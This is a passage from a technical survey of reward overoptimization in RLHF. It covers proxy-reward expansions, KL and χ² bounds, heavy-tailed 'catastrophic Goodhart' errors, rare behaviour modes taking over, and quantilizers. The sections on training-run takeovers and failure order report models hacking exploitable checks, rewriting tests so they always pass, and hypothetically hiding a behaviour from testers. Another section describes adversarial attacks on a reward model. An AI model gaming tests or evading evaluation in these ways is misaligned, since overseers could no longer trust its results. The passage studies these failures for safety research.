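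*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the first-order term to explain why RLHF can make chatbots agree with users' mistakes. It replaces U with a variable that is 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 otherwise. Under weak pressure, answers that endorse the belief become more common if their average reward is higher than that of answers that correct the user. The theorem guarantees this direction only for β below some threshold, whose value it does not give. Above the threshold, a few answers that endorse the belief and have extremely high rewards can reverse the direction.

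*Steered Not Stirred* (Sargood, Gallup and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy produced by tilting by a proxy r with the one produced by tilting by U itself. The KL divergence between them is (β²/2) Var(U − r), plus a remainder of order β³. A proxy that predicts U well on ordinary answers is therefore also good to optimize, as long as β is small. The theorem gives no constant for the remainder, so it does not establish how small β must be.

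### Two worked cases

Suppose r = U + noise, where U and the noise are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Tilting a Gaussian shifts its mean without changing its shape, so every term after the first is zero. The gain in U is exactly β, the gain in r is 2β, and the KL divergence is β². Half of the gain in r is noise, but true utility keeps rising as β increases. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) analyses the same model and concludes that this kind of noise cannot explain why true utility eventually falls in its experiments.

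If Cov(U, r) = 1 and κ(U, r, r) = −0.2, and we drop the higher terms, the gain is β − 0.1β², which peaks at 2.5 when β = 5 and falls back to zero at β = 10. At the peak, the first-order term is 5 and the second-order term is −2.5, half as large. Any curve of the form Aβ − Bβ² peaks where its second term is half the size of its first. A second-order expansion can therefore predict a peak only at pressures where its last term is already large, and the terms it leaves out may be large too.

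An example shows how much the higher terms can matter. Let r be a standard Gaussian and let U = r − 0.1(r² − 1), so that the higher terms are exactly zero. Here r could be the length of an answer, which helps up to a point and then hurts. Adding or subtracting a small cubic term, 0.01(r³ − 3r), gives two variants of U. Under the base policy the variants have a correlation of 0.999 with each other, so noisy ratings of ordinary answers would hardly distinguish them. They also have the same covariance with r and the same κ(U, r, r).

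| β | First-order gain | Second-order gain | True gain, cubic term added | True gain, cubic term subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.476 | 0.474 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.68 | 1.52 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 2.50 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 | −10.00 |

The second-order estimate is within 0.3% of both true values at β = 0.5 but badly wrong for both at β = 5. True utility peaks at β = 3.3 if the cubic term is subtracted and never peaks if it is added. Overoptimization, in which true utility falls while proxy reward keeps rising, therefore first appears at about the point where truncating the expansion becomes unreliable. A negative κ(U, r, r) is still a useful sign that the gains are slowing, but it cannot reliably locate the peak.

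### Locating the peak

The exact condition for a peak is that the covariance of U and r reaches zero under the optimized policy, but the expansion's coefficients describe the base policy. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) also notes that the rate at which a tilt moves probability into problem cases is a covariance under the tilted distribution, so it can change sign as the tilt increases.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) solve for the peak directly in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They study best-of-n sampling and some variants of it. Best-of-n draws n answers from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Their algorithm finds the best setting from a sample of answers that have both proxy and true scores. In one test, they made the proxy perfect except among the top-scoring 5% of 60,000 answers, where a higher proxy score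 meant a lower true one. From about n = 50, their tuned method gave 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n. But it needs true scores for the answers that optimization favours, and an expansion was supposed to work without them.

Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that would make the search easier, but it is too general. The theorem is that, for any bounded true reward, the average under best-of-n either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. Suppose the good answers are those in the top half of the proxy's ranking, except those between the top 1% and the top 0.01%. Best-of-10 then gives a good answer 90% of the time, best-of-1,000 about 10% of the time, and best-of-100,000 almost always, so the average rises, falls and rises again. The theorem needs a further condition, such as that true reward changes direction at most once along the proxy's ranking.

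An expansion around an unoptimized system may sometimes give no early warning that further optimization will reduce true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) represents the possible behaviours in a simple environment as points in a many-sided solid. Training moves in the direction of higher proxy reward until it reaches a face and has to turn. True reward starts to fall at the turn if the angle between the proxy and true rewards is large enough, and keeps rising if the angle is small. Both rewards change linearly along a straight path inside the solid, so an expansion around the starting point would have only a first-order term and would contain no information about the face.

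### Bounds on the remainder

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, gives a bound that holds at any pressure. It assumes that the reward in question is sub-Gaussian under the base policy, meaning that its extreme values are at least as rare as those of a Gaussian with some standard deviation σ. Applied to U, the bound is

|change in average U| ≤ σ √(2KL).

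The proof takes three steps.

1. For any new policy and any t > 0, t times the gain in U is at most KL plus the logarithm of the base policy's average of exp(t(U − Ū)).
2. The sub-Gaussian assumption limits that logarithm to t²σ²/2. Dividing by t, the gain is at most KL/t + tσ²/2.
3. The choice t = √(2KL)/σ makes this as small as possible, which gives σ√(2KL). Repeating the argument with −U limits the loss.

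This bound limits the error from keeping only the expansion's zeroth-order term, which predicts no change in average utility. The error shrinks to zero as KL does. For Gaussian U, the bound cannot be improved without more information, because tilting by U achieves the largest possible gain and tilting by −U the largest possible loss.

The bound limits harm only if the lower tail of true utility is sub-Gaussian. A light upper tail limits only the gain, and the proxy's tails are irrelevant to both. Mroueh points out that developers may know the distribution of the proxy reward but don't know that of the true reward. If the base policy has a small chance of doing something disastrous, the loss can be much larger than its ordinary behaviour suggests. Even with Gaussian tails, the guarantee is weak under strong optimization pressure. At 10 nats, it allows average utility to fall by 4.5 standard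 deviations, to a level lower than all but about one in 250,000 of the base policy's answers.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a more informative bound. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true one under the base policy. They measure distance by the χ² divergence, the base policy's average of (density ratio − 1)², which punishes large density ratios far more than KL does. Write Δr for the gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations. The gain in true utility, also in standard deviations, is then at least

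(1/ρ) (Δr − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)).

For a small enough tilt this is positive whenever ρ is. Weak optimization of a correlated proxy is therefore sure to help on average.

A similar argument bounds the error of the first-order estimate. U can be split into a part proportional to r and a part uncorrelated with r. The first part changes by exactly ρΔr, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the change in the second. The true gain therefore differs from ρΔr by at most √(1 − ρ²) √(χ² − Δr²), again in standard deviations. For a tilt, this bound is of order β².

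In the worked case without the cubic term, the first-order estimate of the gain is β. At β = 1, the error bound is 0.12 and the actual error is 0.10. The bound guarantees that true utility is higher than under the base policy up to about β = 2.4. At the peak, β = 5, the estimated gain is 5, but the error bound is about 38,000. The approximation is therefore well controlled under weak optimization pressure but loses that control well before the peak.

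Even the guarantee for weak pressure depends on knowing ρ and the spread of U exactly. Both are averages over everything the base policy might do, including behaviours too rare to appear in any sample, so heavy-tailed errors and hidden behaviours are a serious threat to the guarantee.

### Smoothed best-of-N

Best-of-N can adjust optimization pressure only in steps, because N has to be a whole number. Even choosing the better of two answers can move the policy up to 0.19 nats of KL divergence from the base policy. A smoothed version draws N answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(βr). At β = 0 it reproduces the base policy, and as β grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N.

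Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, show that its KL divergence from the base policy is at most

log( N / (1 + (N − 1) exp(−βR)) ),

where R is the largest possible reward and the smallest is zero. This is zero at β = 0, as it should be, but near zero it grows in proportion to β, while the true KL divergence grows as β². With N = 100 and βR = 0.1, the bound is about 0.1 nats, roughly eighty times the largest true value. It is correct but too loose to serve as an expansion.

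Aminian and colleagues also bound how far the method falls short of the best possible policy. One term in this bound grows with β if the proxy is inaccurate, and another is proportional to 1/β, so the bound is smallest at some intermediate β. The 1/β term becomes infinite at the base policy, so the bound is uninformative for weak pressure. In their experiments with a one-billion-parameter language model, performance fell at large N when the proxy was a weak reward model, and smoothing reduced the decline. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) finds that performance also rises and then falls with ordinary best-of-N. Its remedy is to subtract a penalty from the scores of answers that are unlike the reward model's usual inputs.

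### The fitted curves

The best-known measurements of overoptimization are those of Gao and colleagues. Human ratings are expensive, so they let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against the proxies and measured the gold reward. With d = √KL, and with constants a and b that depend on the proxy, the gold reward followed

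- d (a − b d) for best-of-n, and
- d (a − b log d) for reinforcement learning.

The best-of-n curve has the form that a second-order expansion predicts, as in the worked case, where the gain is √2 d − 0.2d². Gao and colleagues chose this form using values of n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Two terms can evidently describe average behaviour far beyond the range where their accuracy can be guaranteed. But Gao and colleagues fitted a and b to gold rewards measured under strong pressure rather than calculating them from the base policy, so the constants can absorb the effects of higher-order terms.

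The reinforcement-learning curve summarizes strong optimization well, but it cannot be used to infer the effects of weak optimization. It is not an expansion around the base policy, because its slope is infinite at d = 0. Under Mroueh's bound, the gain divided by d cannot exceed √2 σ, whereas a − b log d grows without limit as d shrinks. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the form probably fails near the origin. They tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which makes the slope finite, but the result extrapolated much worse. A power law also had a finite slope, but it needed an extra constant, and the best fits made it nearly identical to the logarithm.

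"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" warns against using KL divergence to compare optimization methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach a given improvement and to overoptimize. Policy changes unrelated to either the proxy or the true reward increase KL without adding optimization pressure. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a lot while adding little KL. The tilted policy has the lowest KL of any policy with the same average proxy reward, so √(2KL) overstates the tilt for any other method. The excess comes from changes that the expansion does not describe, which may also affect true utility.

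One remedy is to optimize a little, collect new ratings, train a new proxy and repeat. Suppose that in the worked case each new proxy again has a covariance of 1 and a κ(U, r, r) of −0.2 under the latest policy. A single tilt of β = 5 gains 2.5, while five tilts of β = 1 gain 0.9 each, or 4.5 in total. Gao and colleagues do a similar calculation with their reinforcement-learning curve and find that k rounds add bd log k to the final reward. This addition would grow without limit as the steps got shorter, because each round would restart at the curve's infinite initial slope. They expect the law to break down below some minimum step.

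More recent work asks how much pressure a given amount of data can support. In a model with independent Gaussian rewards, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that M comparisons and a KL budget of K can produce a gain of at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Any KL beyond the logarithm is wasted or worse. Ten times as many comparisons raise the useful budget by only 2.3 nats. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. A formula proportional to √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward when the labels had no noise. A formula in log M did almost as well, so the data support slow growth more firmly than they support the square root.

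### Whether the base policy is a safe reference point

Laidlaw and colleagues say reward hacking has happened if optimizing a proxy leaves true reward lower than it was under a base policy. In their traffic simulation, the base policy imitates human drivers, which is a sensible starting point, and the proxy is average speed. Optimizing the proxy without restraint led the automated cars to block the on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast but left other cars waiting indefinitely. True reward fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380. Optimizing with a penalty on χ² divergence from the base policy instead raised it to −1,150.

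A language model's base policy is a less reassuring starting point, because it has learned from human text and demonstrations and may already flatter users or give dangerous advice. The expansion can predict how optimization changes these behaviors, but it can't show whether they were acceptable to begin with. No one has solved the base policy the way physicists have solved the pendulum's small swings. Developers know it only through samples, so it is a safe reference point only to the extent that testing has shown it to be safe.

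Developers can calculate β or KL closely enough for a given method, but estimating the coefficients also requires measuring true utility. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues could measure it only because they used a gold model to define it. In practice, human raters can take the gold model's place, but their ratings are themselves a proxy for true utility.

The remainder is bounded when optimization pressure is weak, but useful systems are rarely in that range. Choosing the best of four answers already pushes √(2KL) past 1. If the base policy completes a task once in a thousand attempts, any policy that completes it reliably must be at least 6.9 nats from the base policy in KL divergence, which puts √(2KL) at 3.7 or more. Training that adds a new ability is therefore strong optimization almost by definition. Some methods, such as quantilizers, limit the density ratio directly and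 need no expansion, but they also restrict how far a system can move from its base policy.

Greater capability could make the expansion parameter larger or smaller. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL, and that the larger policy gained less from optimization. A more capable base policy may therefore need less optimization, although more of the risk then lies in the base policy itself. They also caution that their scaling laws may fail for systems that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which their models could not do.

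Longer tasks make the problem worse because the KL divergence of a whole sequence of actions is the sum of the average divergences at each step. An agent that differs from its base policy by only 0.01 nats per action is 10 nats away after a thousand actions. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a simulation of diabetes treatment in which a policy gave slightly less insulin at each step and the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

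## Rare errors and hidden behaviours that defeat the expansion

Behaviour too rare for any tester to see can defeat the expansion in two ways. If a few answers have enormous, undeserved proxy rewards, the expansion may fail at every pressure above zero. If the base policy almost never shows a behaviour that earns a slightly higher proxy reward, the expansion can remain valid up to strong pressure while its first few terms don't reveal how behaviour will change as pressure rises.

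### Heavy-tailed errors

The error in a proxy is the difference between proxy reward and true utility. This error is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rarer more slowly than exponentially, as large gains and losses do in financial markets. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, limiting a policy's KL divergence from the base policy is nearly useless as a limit on optimization. For any KL limit, however small, and any target, however high, some policy within the limit has an average proxy reward above the target. If true utility is light-tailed, its average hardly changes at such a small KL, so the policy is little or no better than the base policy. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

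The proof constructs the policy directly.

1. Choose a high reward t, and let q be the base policy's probability of exceeding it.
2. Raise that probability from q to c/t, where c is the desired gain. Scale up all the answers above t by the same factor, and scale down the rest slightly.
3. The average reward rises by about c or more, because a fraction c/t of the answers now score above t.
4. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) log(1/q). With a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so a high enough t makes the KL as small as desired.

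For example, suppose that errors above v have probability v⁻³, for v of at least 1. An error above a million then has probability 10⁻¹⁸. Raising that probability to one in a thousand adds at least 1,000 to the average proxy reward, at a KL of about 0.034 nats. If the error were Gaussian with the same standard deviation, 0.87, that KL could raise its average by at most 0.22. Raising the probability of errors above a billion to one in a million also adds at least 1,000, at a KL of about 0.00005 nats.

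The change barely affects KL because KL averages the logarithm of the density ratio. The density ratio for the inflated answers is 10¹⁵, but its logarithm is only 35, and only one answer in a thousand is inflated. The χ² divergence is about 10¹² because it squares the ratio.

The problem is worse for the tilted policy, which doesn't exist at any positive β when the reward has a heavy tail. Making its probabilities sum to 1 means dividing by the base policy's average of exp(βr). For any x, that average is at least exp(βx) times the probability that r exceeds x. With a heavy tail, this product grows without limit as x does, for every positive β, so the average is infinite and the expansion has nothing to approximate. The quartic integral was infinite at negative g, and its series still gave good answers for small positive g, but here the average is infinite at the positive values of β that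 training has to use.

With the v⁻³ tail, the third cumulant of the reward is infinite, which would warn a theorist who knew the exact distribution. A log-normal error (the exponential of a Gaussian) gives no such warning, because all its cumulants are finite. Every coefficient of the expansion can then be finite even though the tilted policy doesn't exist.

Strictly speaking, no real reward model has a heavy tail, since a model that reads texts of limited length has a largest possible reward. Kwa and colleagues count a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if a heavy-tailed formula describes it well up to very large values. A maximum restores the expansion, but only for very small β. Suppose that any error above a million in the example is reduced to a million. The tilted policy then exists at every β and looks normal until β is close to 0.00004. At about that point, half of its answers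 have errors at or near the maximum and the average error is about half a million, while the first-order estimate of the increase in average error is 0.00003.

True utility can fall far below the base policy's if its own lower tail is heavy, which would fit the word "catastrophic" better than a policy that is merely no better than the base. The construction then applies to disasters as well as to proxy errors, so a policy with a tiny KL divergence from the base policy can have arbitrarily low average utility. Mroueh's bound on the loss of utility therefore requires a light lower tail.

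The theorem also shows only that bad policies exist. Training still has to find them. Reinforcement learning reinforces only answers that it samples, and it will almost never sample one with probability 10⁻¹⁸ unless training has already made it more likely. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary KL penalty, both the reward and the KL will probably grow large, so true utility might grow too. They are more pessimistic about a fixed limit on KL. In their informal model, a system can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the proxy and how severely. Once its proxy reward is large, it gains more by lowering quality to make the exploits more severe than by making them rarer.

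### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and used Starling to score 16,000 chatbot-generated sequences. The rewards looked roughly Gaussian for the smaller model on random tokens and for Starling on the chatbot's text, but Starling's rewards on random tokens were ambiguous.

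Samples of this size contain little information about events rarer than one in tens of thousands, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring sequences with a method designed for attacking language models. The best sequence scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3, and the chatbot had a probability of about exp(−1,340) of producing it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward at a KL divergence of 13 nats, whereas with a heavy-tailed reward the gain would have been large relative to the divergence.

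These results are reassuring about the two models tested, but a stronger search might have found higher rewards. A light-tailed reward also doesn't guarantee a light-tailed error. Heavy tails in the error and in true utility could in principle cancel, although Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely.

More recent experiments suggest that optimization can create the heavy tail. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They then trained a small language model to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model by feeding it tokens directly, without turning them into readable text. Such attacks can get very high rewards for gibberish. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a Gaussian's. The attacked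 model's score kept rising, while the score from a second reward model rose and then fell. The attack is an extreme case, since an ordinary chatbot has to produce text, but it shows that measuring the tail on the base policy's answers isn't enough, particularly if developers optimize in rounds and each new policy serves as the base for the next.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues made the tail heavier by raising the size of each proxy reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping its sign, which leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model now rose and then collapsed. Two proxies that rank answers the same way can therefore lead to very different policies. Best-of-n would have been unaffected, because it uses only the ranking.

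Replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large density ratios more heavily, prevented the collapse in both experiments. The accompanying theorem guarantees only that the proxy reward stays finite at a fixed divergence, so the evidence that true utility benefits is experimental.

### Weak, strong and benign versions of Goodhart's law

Another way to model optimization, besides tilting, is to keep only the answers with the highest proxy rewards, which makes sense whether or not the tail is heavy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how true utility changes as the fraction kept shrinks. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, in which further selection becomes useless, from a strong one, in which it becomes harmful. If the error is independent of true utility, the outcome depends mainly on the tails of their two distributions.

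| True utility | Error | Effect of stronger selection on average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Gaussian | Keeps rising, though proxy and utility become almost uncorrelated among the answers kept |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises, then stays level |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to its unoptimized level |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail | Keeps rising, and the proxy becomes nearly perfect |

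A power-law error causes harm because of how far it overshoots. When such an error exceeds a threshold x, it does so by an average amount proportional to x. A poor answer needs a larger error than a good one to be selected, so it tends to overshoot by more. Among the selected answers, the worse ones therefore get the highest proxy rewards.

Harm can start even when selection is weak. For a bounded utility and a power-law error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and utility. By this rule, a correlation of 0.99 allows selecting the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are rough and depend on the shape of the tail as well as on ρ, but they show that a high correlation guarantees little if the errors are heavy-tailed.

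In all these cases utility ends no lower than where it started. That is no longer guaranteed if the error depends on utility. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a proxy whose error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of utility, but has a heavier tail at lower levels. As selection becomes stronger, average utility falls without limit. The first two terms of the expansion would not reveal this danger, because their coefficients depend on the error only through its average and variance at each level of utility, and so are the same as for harmless independent noise.

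Light-tailed errors can also do harm if they depend on utility. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true utility is a standard Gaussian. The error is zero for answers more than one standard deviation from the average, and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 for all the others. Keeping the top 37% of answers by proxy reward gives an average utility of 0.74, but keeping the top 2% gives only 0.32, because most of the very high scores belong to mediocre answers with large errors. As selection becomes extreme, average utility slowly rises back towards 1, because answers at the upper edge of the noisy range need slightly smaller errors to reach a high score. Kwa and colleagues state instead that it returns to zero. Either way, the gain stays limited, whereas with independent errors it would grow without limit.

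They suspect that this kind of dependence explains the overoptimization Gao and colleagues measured, since the reward models in their own tests appeared to have light tails. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms (2026)* includes a similarly small example, in which a reward that looks predictive during training lowers the true rate of acceptable answers.

Dependence between utility and error isn't always harmful. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove that if the two are jointly Gaussian and utility varies more than error, average utility keeps rising as selection strengthens, whatever their correlation. They call this case benign. In another case, large errors go with low utility, the error follows a power law, and selection drives utility to its minimum. Utility then falls faster if the error has a lighter tail, because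 a large error requires a lower utility. Heavy tails are therefore a warning sign, but developers also need to know which answers have the large errors.

### A rare mode of behaviour

An expansion can mislead even if every reward is small and every average is finite. Suppose that a base policy has two modes of behaviour. In mode A, the ordinary one, it earns a proxy reward of 0. In mode B it earns 1, perhaps by tampering with the test that determines its reward. The base policy is in mode B with probability exp(−20), or about once in 490 million answers. Under a tilt of β, mode B's share of the answers is very nearly

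1 / (1 + exp(20 − β)).

| β | True share of mode B | Second-order estimate | Average number of answers needed to see mode B once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000000002 | 0.000000002 | 490 million |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.0000001 | 22,000 |
| 15 | 0.007 | 0.0000003 | 150 |
| 18 | 0.12 | 0.0000004 | 8 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.0000005 | 2 |
| 25 | 0.993 | 0.0000007 | 1 |

The slope of the share at β = 0 is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so a developer who measured it perfectly would conclude that mode B doesn't matter. Adding second-order terms would hardly change that conclusion. Even a tenth-order expansion predicts a share of only 1% at β = 20, where the true share is half. The series converges for every β below about 20, which makes it better behaved than the series for the quartic integral or QED. But it needs dozens of terms at the pressures that matter, and nobody could measure that many coefficients for a behaviour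 that occurs once in 490 million answers.

The other measures of pressure don't help either. The expansion's small parameter, β times the standard deviation of the reward, is only 0.0009 at β = 20 because nearly all of the base policy's rewards are identical. The KL divergence rises from 0.0004 nats at β = 10 to 9.3 nats at β = 20.

If mode B has a base probability of exp(−L) and a proxy advantage of δ, it takes over at about β = L/δ. Its share rises from 1% to 99% as β increases by about 9/δ. A rarer mode takes over later, and more abruptly relative to the pressure already applied. In the limit of very large L, the change becomes a true phase transition, like the sudden magnetization that an expansion around zero interaction misses at every order. The heavy-tailed example with a maximum error of a million behaves the same way, with L = 41 and δ = 1,000,000, because capping a heavy tail turns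 it into a rare mode with a huge advantage.

Samples taken during optimization give some warning. A developer who checks 1,000 answers at each stage should start seeing mode B at about β = 13, when it makes up one answer in a thousand. The developer can then stop or collect new ratings that penalize mode B, but only if the optimization pressure rises gradually and the developer can recognize that mode B is bad.

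### Takeovers in training runs

Several experiments in 2026 found behaviour resembling a rare mode that takes over. *Countdown-Code (2026)* trained eight models on a task with an exploitable check, and only two learned to exploit it during reinforcement learning. It then fine-tuned the other six on about 15,600 examples, of which fewer than 200 (1.2%) demonstrated the exploit. Afterwards the models' hacking rates were still close to zero, so an ordinary test at that point would hardly have detected the demonstrations' effect. But all six learned to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and in two of them the rate peaked at 80% to 90% during training.

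Early trends can be misleading. In *From Rebound to Remedy (2026)*, two small language models could rewrite the tests for the programming problems they were given. They tried this in the first ten training steps or so, failed, and went back to solving the problems honestly. After about step 25, they learned to replace the tests with code that always passed, and this behaviour dominated the rest of training. The same pattern appeared in all five runs for both models. Extrapolating from steps 10 to 25 would have led to the wrong conclusion that test rewriting was disappearing.

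*SimHack (2026)* finds that the initial rate of hacking isn't enough to predict when hacking will take over. Some policies that hacked more often at the start took longer to reach that point, and the same initial policy reached it at very different times under different training recipes. One possible reason, based on the two-mode example, is that the takeover point L/δ depends on the proxy advantage as well as on rarity, and the number of training steps needed to reach it depends on how quickly the recipe applies pressure. But L and δ also change during real training as the policy discovers new exploits and improves old ones, and a tilt of a fixed base policy doesn't capture those changes.

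*Rate or Fate? (2026)* presents a mathematical model of reinforcement learning with noisy rewards. Without a KL penalty, the share of bad answers goes to either zero or one, with a sharp transition between them. Any KL penalty, however weak, replaces this transition with a smooth equilibrium. This smoothness is little reassurance by itself, because with a weak penalty the equilibrium can be arbitrarily close to all bad answers, and the share of mode B in the two-mode example is also a smooth function of β.

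### The order in which failures appear

Alignment researchers often divide the failures described by Goodhart's law into four kinds. In a regressional failure, selecting for a noisy proxy also selects for noise. In a causal failure, the proxy and true utility are correlated, but raising the proxy doesn't raise utility. For example, careful answers may tend to be long, but padding a careless one doesn't improve it. In an extremal failure, optimization reaches unusual answers for which the normal relationship no longer holds. In an adversarial failure, an agent deliberately manipulates the proxy. Researchers commonly expect these failures to appear generally in this order as optimization gets stronger.

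If so, experience with weak optimization is a poor guide to strong optimization, because the failures seen first differ in kind from those that follow. The expansion captures some kinds of failure better than others. Regressional failure appears in the first-order term, as in the Gaussian example, where half the gain in proxy reward was noise. Causal failure mostly lies outside the expansion. Tilting selects among answers that the base policy already gives, so an existing correlation carries over to first order, but training can also teach a model to pad its answers. A low-order expansion also misses a rare mode like B, which is an extremal failure.

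Adversarial failure is even harder to handle, because sampling may no longer provide the warning it did in the two-mode example. A system that can detect tests may never show mode B to a tester, even if mode B would be common in use. Strong optimization might itself produce such a system, in which case no measurement of the base policy could reveal it.

Milder problems tend to become noticeable before a rare mode takes over, but not always. A mode takes over at about β = L/δ, so a rare mode with a large enough advantage can take over first. In the heavy-tailed example with a maximum error of a million, this happened at β = 0.00004. Developers therefore can't count on a long period of mild, predictable disappointment.

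*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* explains sudden failures geometrically. The possible behaviours form a solid, and the training path turns when it reaches one of the solid's faces. Its experiments tested how often this turn is harmful in grid worlds, random environments and branching trees, using many pairs of true and proxy rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. The rewards were random, so this isn't an estimate of how often carefully designed proxies fail. But the environments were small and every reward was bounded, so the effect can occur without heavy tails or an adversary.

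The geometry also provides a stopping rule. If the angle between the proxy and true rewards is known to be at most θ, and the training path makes an angle φ with the proxy reward, then true reward must still be rising as long as φ + θ is below 90 degrees. The rule therefore stops training once the proxy reward gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its maximum. If θ is 30 degrees, training stops when the rate of gain falls below half its maximum. In the experiments, this rule prevented every fall in true reward but gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

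This guarantee uses information from along the path instead of an expansion around the start. Testers can't estimate the angle θ from ordinary behaviour, because it counts every action in every situation, however rarely the base policy takes it. A mode they have never seen could make θ much larger than they believe. The rule also requires tracking how often the system takes each action in each situation, which is feasible in a grid world but not for a language model.

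Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, go further and argue that nobody can locate the point of failure in advance, because it depends on the tail of the error, which is as hard to specify as the true goal. They conclude that strong Goodhart failure is a plausible default for general-purpose AI and that developers need a principled limit on optimization. The first argument is persuasive when there is no bound like θ. The claim about the default is weaker, because it rests on the many ways errors could grow rather than on measurements, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared light-tailed. It is also unclear how developers would know that a given limit lies safely below the point of failure if nobody can locate that point.

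### Whether bounded rewards help

Kwa and colleagues point out that a light-tailed or bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, and that developers can sometimes transform or clip a heavy-tailed one. Clipping has a drawback if true utility is itself heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one. The drawback is probably small for ratings of a chatbot's answers, so developers can largely prevent this failure.

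A bound alone doesn't remove the second failure. The rewards in the two-mode example are always 0 or 1, and mode B still takes over. The same seems true of the experiments on programming and other checkable tasks. Their rewards came mainly from passing automatic checks, so no single answer could earn an enormous score. Hacking still spread because it earned the reward more reliably than honest attempts did.

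A low enough bound can help, though. Tilting changes the odds between two answers only if their rewards differ. If honest answers regularly earn the maximum, a hack that earns the same maximum stays as rare relative to them as it was in the base policy. For example, suppose the base policy solves a task honestly once in a thousand attempts and hacks it with probability exp(−20), and both earn 1. However strong the tilt, there will be about two hacks for every million honest solutions. The protection fails on tasks that the system can't solve honestly, where hacking is the only way to earn the reward. A low bound also removes any incentive to improve on answers that already earn the maximum.

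Bounded rewards also limit how early a rare mode can take over. If all rewards lie within a range R, tilting can multiply the probability of any behaviour by at most exp(βR). With R = 1 and β = 10, a mode with a base probability of exp(−20) can't exceed a probability of about 0.00005 after tilting, however badly the reward misjudges it. The only thing we need to know about the mode is an upper bound on how often the base policy enters it.

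## Limiting selection: guarantees that need no expansion

A developer can also limit the density ratio directly, whatever the rewards look like, by allowing only policies that satisfy π(y) ≤ M π₀(y) for every action y, where M is the chosen cap.

Now let C(y) be any cost that is never negative, such as the number of people an action harms, or 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for anything else. Then

average cost under π = Σ π(y) C(y) ≤ M Σ π₀(y) C(y) = M × average cost under the base policy.

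This proof uses neither the proxy reward nor the shape of any tail. The developer doesn't need to know which actions are costly, only how much C the base policy incurs on average. Researchers call this approach mild optimization because it limits how hard a system pursues its goal without correcting the goal.

### Quantilizers

The standard example is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in 2015. It has one setting, a fraction q between 0 and 1.

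1. Rank all the actions that the base policy might take by proxy reward.
2. Starting from the top, keep actions until their combined probability under the base policy is q.
3. Choose one of these at random, in proportion to its base probability.

Each remaining action becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and the others become impossible. The density ratio therefore never exceeds 1/q, and the average of any non-negative loss is at most 1/q times its average under the base policy. If the base policy causes a catastrophe once in a billion actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in ten million. At q = 1 the quantilizer is the base policy, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer that chooses the best action the base policy could take.

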